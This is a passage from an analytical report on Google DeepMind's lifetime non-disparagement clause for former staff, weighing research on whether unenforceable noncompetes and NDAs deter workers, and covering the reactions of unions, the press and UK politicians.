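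She might still decide not to publish. An average of £1,000 includes a small chance of losing her savings, and most of the benefit of her article would go to other people. The two probabilities are her own guesses, so the clause can deter her even if Google does not intend to use it and no court would uphold it.

Finding out whether a clause is enforceable takes time and money. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argues that a company drafting mass contracts is much better placed than the people signing them to work out what a court would enforce. It proposes penalising companies that include clearly unenforceable terms. DeepMind's clause might escape that penalty because its legal force is uncertain, but the uncertainty makes it harder for an engineer to know where she stands, since even a good solicitor could only estimate her chances.

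The calculation leaves out people like Beth Barnes, who would keep their word even if they were certain that nobody would sue.

### Noncompetes that courts will not enforce

A few American states, most famously California, refuse to enforce noncompetes, but employers there use them anyway. Researchers can therefore compare workers whose noncompetes are enforceable with those whose noncompetes are not. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) makes this comparison using a 2014 survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Both in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that don't, workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often than workers without them, and those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors.

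*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), the team's earlier paper on the same survey, reports that about 40% of the workers surveyed said a noncompete had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who believed their employer would sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. How strictly the state enforced noncompetes was unrelated to whether workers saw theirs as a barrier.

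Reminders seemed to matter even more than beliefs. Workers whose employer had reminded them of the clause were 39 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. Once the researchers accounted for reminders, the apparent effect of beliefs shrank sharply.

These are correlations in what people recalled about their own decisions. Employers don't hand out noncompetes or reminders at random, and a firm may remind the people it would be most willing to sue. Also, 67% of those who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision about moving, so a clause can evidently deter a large minority without affecting most people's decisions.

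Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tended to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes were enforceable, including their own. This mistake probably led some to pass up better jobs. Giving employees accurate information about enforceability changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause still influenced their decisions about whether to take a new job. Since the experiment recorded intentions, it can't show how many people would actually have moved.

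### An experiment with a clause nobody would use

Cowgill and his co-authors avoided many of these problems by running a field experiment in 2023. They worked with an investment firm, Firm A, to offer nearly 14,000 freelance recruiters short-term work screening résumés. They randomized whether a recruiter's contract contained a six-month noncompete, and whether the clause appeared prominently on the first page or in its usual place on page seven. Every contract had a confidentiality clause. Firm A had agreed never to enforce either restriction, but the contract read like any other.

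Few recruiters studied page seven. Half of those who opened a contract with the clause there spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page.

About a month after the task, a competitor, Firm B, offered the same recruiters work. At first the noncompetes had no detectable effect on who accepted, even when they had been on page one. Firm A then sent a reminder of continuing obligations, as employers often do after people leave. After that, 39% of the recruiters who had worked for Firm A without a noncompete had an open contract with Firm B. The researchers estimate that signing a prominent noncompete lowered that share by about 12 percentage points, and signing one on page seven lowered it by about 20.

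The less visible clause had the larger effect. Cowgill and colleagues suggest this is because the people willing to sign a prominent noncompete were disproportionately those who doubted that anyone would enforce it. The recruiters who had overlooked theirs had made no such judgment, and many of them probably learned of the clause from the reminder. Some DeepMind staff seem to have been in a similar position in October, when Liguori's interview prompted them to check their contracts.

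The effect was about as large for recruiters living in states that don't enforce noncompetes. This is weaker evidence that unenforceable clauses deter people than it seems, because the contracts specified Florida law, which favors employers on noncompetes, and a recruiter in California could reasonably have worried that it would apply.

In the last stage, Firm A released some recruiters from their noncompetes several months early, again at random. Those released were 20% more likely to apply for a competitor's vacancy than those still waiting. The release changed what people did even though their real legal risk had been zero all along, which gives some support to the DeepMind staff who want the clause deleted. However, the recruiters still waiting had received no promise of non-enforcement, so the experiment can't show how much a release adds to an assurance like Google's.

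In the experiment, only about 4% of the recruiters who completed Firm A's task passed one of its confidential résumés to Firm B, and removing the noncompete did not raise that share. The confidentiality clause seems to have been enough to protect the résumés without an extra restriction, though a résumé is a much simpler secret than the design of an AI model.

### Studies of confidentiality agreements

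Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied speech more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They found that average ratings on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, then fell by about 5%, and complaints to federal agencies rose.

The final version of the study came out in 2026 and used millions of reviews. It found that ratings fell by about 6%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Workers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", which suggests that the laws freed workers to criticize and didn't just lead them to write more. Reviewers also became less likely to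 hide details about themselves.

The summary counts non-disparagement agreements as a type of NDA, so the study is more relevant to DeepMind's clause than the research on noncompetes is. But Sockin and colleagues note that the same laws also strengthened protection against retaliation. Reviewers may have become bolder because their contracts could no longer silence them or because their employers could no longer safely punish them, and the figures don't separate these effects.

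*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) studied the business press, which is closer still to what Liguori did. After states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct, affected companies received more news coverage than comparable ones elsewhere, and its tone became significantly more negative. The increase came mostly from stories on subjects like legal trouble and social responsibility, and was concentrated among companies that, like Google, have large workforces and high media visibility. The researchers reasonably infer that employees were sharing more bad news, but a published article seldom identifies everyone who talked to the reporter.

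In both studies, a legislature had limited what the agreements could forbid, which is more like deleting a clause than promising not to enforce it. The laws also dealt with misconduct, whereas much of what DeepMind's staff want to criticise is lawful.

### What carries over to DeepMind

Workers respond to what they believe about a clause, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Of the findings in these studies, this is the most likely to apply to DeepMind. Its researchers are better educated than most people in the studies and can afford lawyers, but being an expert in machine learning doesn't mean knowing contract law. In the 2014 survey, respondents at every level of education were about equally likely to say that a noncompete had contributed to their turning down an offer from a competitor.

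The findings on reminders should worry former staff. If a line in a leaving letter is the main deterrent, Google could keep its promise not to enforce the clause and still discourage people from speaking, perhaps unintentionally. A promise never to cite the clause would therefore matter more than it might seem.

The size of the effect found for noncompetes doesn't carry over to non-disparagement clauses. Someone who breaks a noncompete usually gets a job and a salary in return, while someone who criticises Google in a newspaper gains little for herself and may put off future employers. A small legal risk could therefore be enough to stop her. But people who speak out from conscience may be unusually hard to deter, as Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement suggests. The first difference would make the effect larger and the second would make it smaller, and data on noncompetes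 can't show which matters more.

Unlike the information Prescott and Starr gave workers, which was neutral researchers' description of the law, Google's assurance is an interested party's description of its own behaviour, and Google has not said that the clause is void. The assurance is more useful in one respect, because Google knows its own intentions better than any lawyer does. But an employee who already distrusts management over military contracts may not believe it.

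### Why the people who spoke do not settle the matter

Liguori spoke to the BBC despite her lifetime ban, so the clause doesn't silence everybody. Colleagues had criticised Google openly before her. When the company signed its Pentagon agreement, Alex Turner, then still employed at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, and Nolan reported that several employees were criticising the deal publicly. It isn't known whether their contracts contained the clause. If not, their criticism isn't evidence that people bound by it feel free to speak.

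Even a long list of people who knowingly broke the ban would leave out those who stayed silent because of it. Journalists could still find critics to interview if the clause had stopped nine out of ten from speaking.

The anonymous interviews are also hard to interpret, because the employees who spoke to the Post still worked for Google and would have had good reason to hide their names even without a non-disparagement clause. The Glassdoor reviewers' greater openness doesn't show which fear matters more, since the new laws eased both.

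People are often reluctant to speak even without such a clause. Turner writes that nearly all the senior and respected people he asked to act during his campaign declined, and not all of them worked for Google. People may decline because they disagree, are busy, or think they can do more good in private.

One person can also have several sufficient reasons to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer at DeepMind fears both losing her job and being sued, and either fear alone would keep her silent. Deleting the clause would make no difference while she worked there, and neither would a guarantee against dismissal if the clause remained. She would be free to speak only if both threats were removed. The clause's separate effect should be easier to see after she leaves, though she may still need a reference or want a job at a laboratory that dislikes public critics.

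### Data that would separate the causes

Google's change to its contracts makes it possible to compare engineers who joined shortly before it with those who joined shortly after. The two groups do similar work and face similar risks to their careers, but only the earlier recruits are barred from disparaging Google after they leave. If the later recruits criticised Google more often after leaving, the clause would be a likely reason.

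Few people who leave criticise the company publicly, so a difference between the old and new contracts would be hard to detect. If 2% of leavers on the old contracts criticised it publicly and 4% of those on the new ones did, a researcher would need about 1,100 leavers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. It might take many years for that many people to leave DeepMind, and the assurance to former staff would make the comparison less clear in the meantime.

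An anonymous survey could give an answer much sooner. It would describe the same engineer to everyone, with the same worry about a model, but randomly vary whether she still works at DeepMind and what her contract says. The contract might have no ban on criticism, a ban, a ban with Google's assurance, or a ban from which Google had released her in writing. Respondents would say whether they would publish under their own name in her place. Simply asking staff whether they are afraid to speak would not be enough, since a yes could refer to a lawsuit, a manager or a future employer.

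If 20% of people said they would publish in one version and 30% in another, about 300 answers to each would probably be enough to detect the difference. People don't always do what they say they would, but the results would separate fear of the contract from fear of the boss. They would also show how an assurance compares with a release, which the recruiter experiment did not test.

Google has some of the most useful evidence. It could report how often it has mentioned the clause to departing or former staff since 2023, in exit interviews, leaving letters or lawyers' correspondence. If it never did, the recruiter experiment would suggest that the clause had deterred fewer people than its wording implies, at least before the publicity of October 2026. If Google had reminded everyone who left, the fact that it has not sued anyone would be much less reassuring.

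## How former staff, unions, commentators and politicians reacted

Sofia Liguori told openDemocracy that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's assurance addresses the risk of being sued. Breese (2026) calls it good news for her in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, the Tech Policy Press version of the same interview, but there are few published comments on the assurance from Liguori herself.

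She distinguished the fear of being fired from the fear of being sued, which usually occur together. Dismissal would have meant losing a job she no longer wanted to do, whereas a lawsuit could have affected her after she left.

Ette Media also quotes her as saying that "fighting back matters" and that change is possible when enough people stand together. The quotation comes right after the news of Google's assurance, but Liguori recorded her interview days before the Post's story, so she may have been talking about activism in general. Andreas Kirsch's public congratulations to her also came before Google's answer.

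Liguori's account of her last year at DeepMind is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act on Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language".

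Breese reports that openDemocracy has seen the letter, but the evidence for the deletions is Liguori's account. Whether an army uses a company's tools to pick targets is clearly a question about responsibility, though Google might reply that war is a different subject from AI safety, and many employers moderate what staff post at work. Staff later mocked the non-disparagement clause on an internal platform, apparently without having their posts deleted, so they may have been freer to post about some subjects than others.

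openDemocracy introduced Breese's interview as the story of a resignation that led to a "Google U-turn on silencing ex-staff". Liguori probably did help to bring the assurance about, since her colleagues checked their contracts after hearing her and an executive then had to answer them. But "U-turn" suggests that Google had been enforcing the ban against former staff and stopped, and no example of that has become public. It may also have changed the terms for new hires before she said anything to the BBC.

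### The union campaign

After the vote in May, a series of meetings about voluntary recognition between DeepMind staff, their unions and the company went badly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, whose result would legally bind Google.

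John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as box-ticking. Chadfield has no contract with DeepMind, so he could make the complaint under his own name. Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't, and had acted in good faith from the start.

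The unions' application was for recognition and did not concern the clause. They filed it nine days after the Post's story, but the campaign had been running for months, so it would be wrong to treat the filing as a reply to Google's assurance.

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, interviewed two union supporters at the London office, again anonymously. Writing on 1 December, she expected the vote soon. The supporters told her they hoped more than half of the 1,200 employees would take part. She writes that a simple majority of votes would be enough, so the union could win with 301 votes if 600 people voted. Bot Mutiny gives a figure of about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles". The two numbers may describe different groups, which would matter to a researcher who sees risky test results but doesn't work on a product.

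The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let armies automate killing. This right would have helped someone like Liguori to stay at DeepMind. But an engineer who turned down a military project could still be unable to tell a newspaper why, unless the union also won a change to the non-disparagement clause.

Steinhorn also reports that the campaign took some of its inspiration from Serbia's student movement, which had no leader or public face. Such a movement suits people under a ban on criticism, since nobody has to become the named critic whom the company could sue. But the public again hears from "two employees" and can't judge how many others agree with them.

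### How the press told the story

Most of the headlines were about silencing. IBTimes UK wrote of a "lifetime gag". In France, *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* (Rochefort, 2026) described employees whose contracts stopped them from telling the world what they knew about AI's effects. Even Radar Digital, whose article is among the more balanced, illustrated it with a stone statue with red tape over its mouth.

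Wilkins was the most critical, calling non-disparagement agreements "a kind of legal corporate censorship". 24 Канал's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report, follows his article almost sentence by sentence and leaves out the same facts. Details also changed as outlets retold the story. Spider's Web describes a discussion on a messaging platform and Wilkins describes one in a discussion group, but 24 Канал describes a meeting attended by dozens of workers.

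An outlet could stress silencing and still report Google's side, as the table shows.

| Outlet or writer | Main emphasis | Reports that Google doesn't enforce the ban on former staff | Reports the change for new hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins | Censorship that frightens staff | No | No |
| 24 Канал | Censorship that frightens staff | No | No |
| The A.V. Club | AI's makers have silenced those who know it best | Yes | Yes |
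| Jornal 24 Horas | Staff want to reveal the truth about AI | No | Yes |
| Radar Digital | Old contracts remain in dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Spider's Web | Staff demand a right to warn, but critics can be wrong | Yes | Yes |

The first two articles in the table do not mention that Google had already given an assurance, or that staff wanted something firmer.

Spider's Web questioned the critics as well as the company, pointing out that an employee who attacks her employer may be biased or wrong. The other articles lacked a similar caution and would have been better with one.

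Neither Wilkins nor The A.V. Club gives an example of a warning that the clause prevented, which leaves a gap in the silencing story regardless of Google's reply. This is partly unavoidable, since an employee who described the warning would be giving it, but an anonymous source could have said what kind of problem it concerned. The A.V. Club's example of the dangers of AI is a lawsuit by parents in North Carolina, who allege that Google's AI encouraged their daughter to kill herself. One of the Post's anonymous employees said insiders are "often" the only source of such news, but the public learned of this case through a court.

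### Burnham's plan for NDAs

In the last week of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced changes to the law on NDAs. Victims of crime or workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone, even if they had signed one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Since October 2025, victims of crime in England and Wales have been able to speak to certain people, such as the police, a lawyer or close family, despite having signed an NDA. The change would let them speak to journalists too.

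The plan as announced would do very little for a DeepMind employee who wants to warn people about AI. Its protection depends on whether the speaker has been the victim of a crime or of harassment, and watching a model fail a safety test does not make an engineer a victim of either. It also would not cover Liguori's objection to military contracts or Kirsch's objection to Google's governance. They would still have to rely on existing whistleblowing law, if their statements qualify, or on Google's assurance.

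It could help when harassment and a dispute over a model overlap. Suppose a manager sexually harasses an engineer after she objects to a model's release. She could presumably tell anyone about the harassment, including how it began, but not hand over the test results that she and the manager had argued about. If he had only shouted at her and taken her off the project, whether she could talk about it would depend on how the government defines harassment. British equality law ties harassment to characteristics such as sex, race or disability, and a quarrel over testing isn't related to any of these.

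The plan is a much better fit for DeepMind's 2022 dispute over NDAs in harassment cases.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams's lecture

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director of global public policy, wanted the government to go further. She gave the annual Orwell lecture at London's Southbank Centre on 26 November. Her memoir, *Careless People*, makes allegations about Facebook's treatment of teenagers, among other things. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputes the book and her legal case. Meta failed to stop publication but obtained an emergency order that restricts what she can say, so she could not discuss her own experience directly, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

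Her case is closer to DeepMind's than the term "NDA" suggests, because it involved a non-disparagement clause in the severance agreement she signed in 2017. An American arbitrator issued the order in March 2025 after finding that she had probably broken that clause. A large technology company therefore invoked a ban on criticism more than seven years after an employee left. An English court might be slower to grant such an order, and Google has said that it doesn't enforce its own clause against people who have left, but the case helps explain why a former DeepMind engineer would want that assurance in writing.

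In the lecture, Wynn-Williams argued that parliaments, the press and the law are all outside the companies, while "the people who know are on the inside". She said the technology industry had learned to buy silence by contract, and that society was relying on the people the industry had silenced to warn about its most dangerous product. She welcomed Burnham's commitment but asked for more: "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak."

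The first of these requests matters most at DeepMind. Google has already dropped the post-employment ban for new hires, so a law that applied only to future contracts would barely help its staff after they left. The law would need to cover existing agreements too. Governments are usually reluctant to change private agreements, and they have some reason to be, since a company may have paid a large settlement for silence and the other party may have wanted privacy as well. That objection is weaker for an ordinary employment contract, in which the employee promised silence on her first day and got no separate payment for it.

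"Ban NDAs" is harder to support as it stands, because a literal ban would let an engineer publish source code or instructions for misusing a model. Wynn-Williams presumably meant contracts that hide wrongdoing or forbid criticism, but a law has to specify that. Parliament could pass a strict rule on confidentiality without affecting DeepMind's non-disparagement clause.

Political Quarterly concluded from the lecture that legal threats make people beyond the immediate target censor themselves, and called for stronger protection for whistleblowers. The experiment with freelance recruiters gives some support to the idea that people respond to clauses nobody intends to use. Neither the lecture nor the article proposes a detailed rule for AI staff that covers matters such as who should receive a warning or how serious the risk would have to be.

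### Google after 5 November

Hewett's statement about the union, which WIRED published in mid-November, does not address the clause. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no report that Google had changed its existing contracts or released anyone from them. Google may have written to individuals privately, but a letter to everyone under the ban would have been hard to keep from the press. OpenAI's May 2024 notice to its former staff was reported almost immediately.
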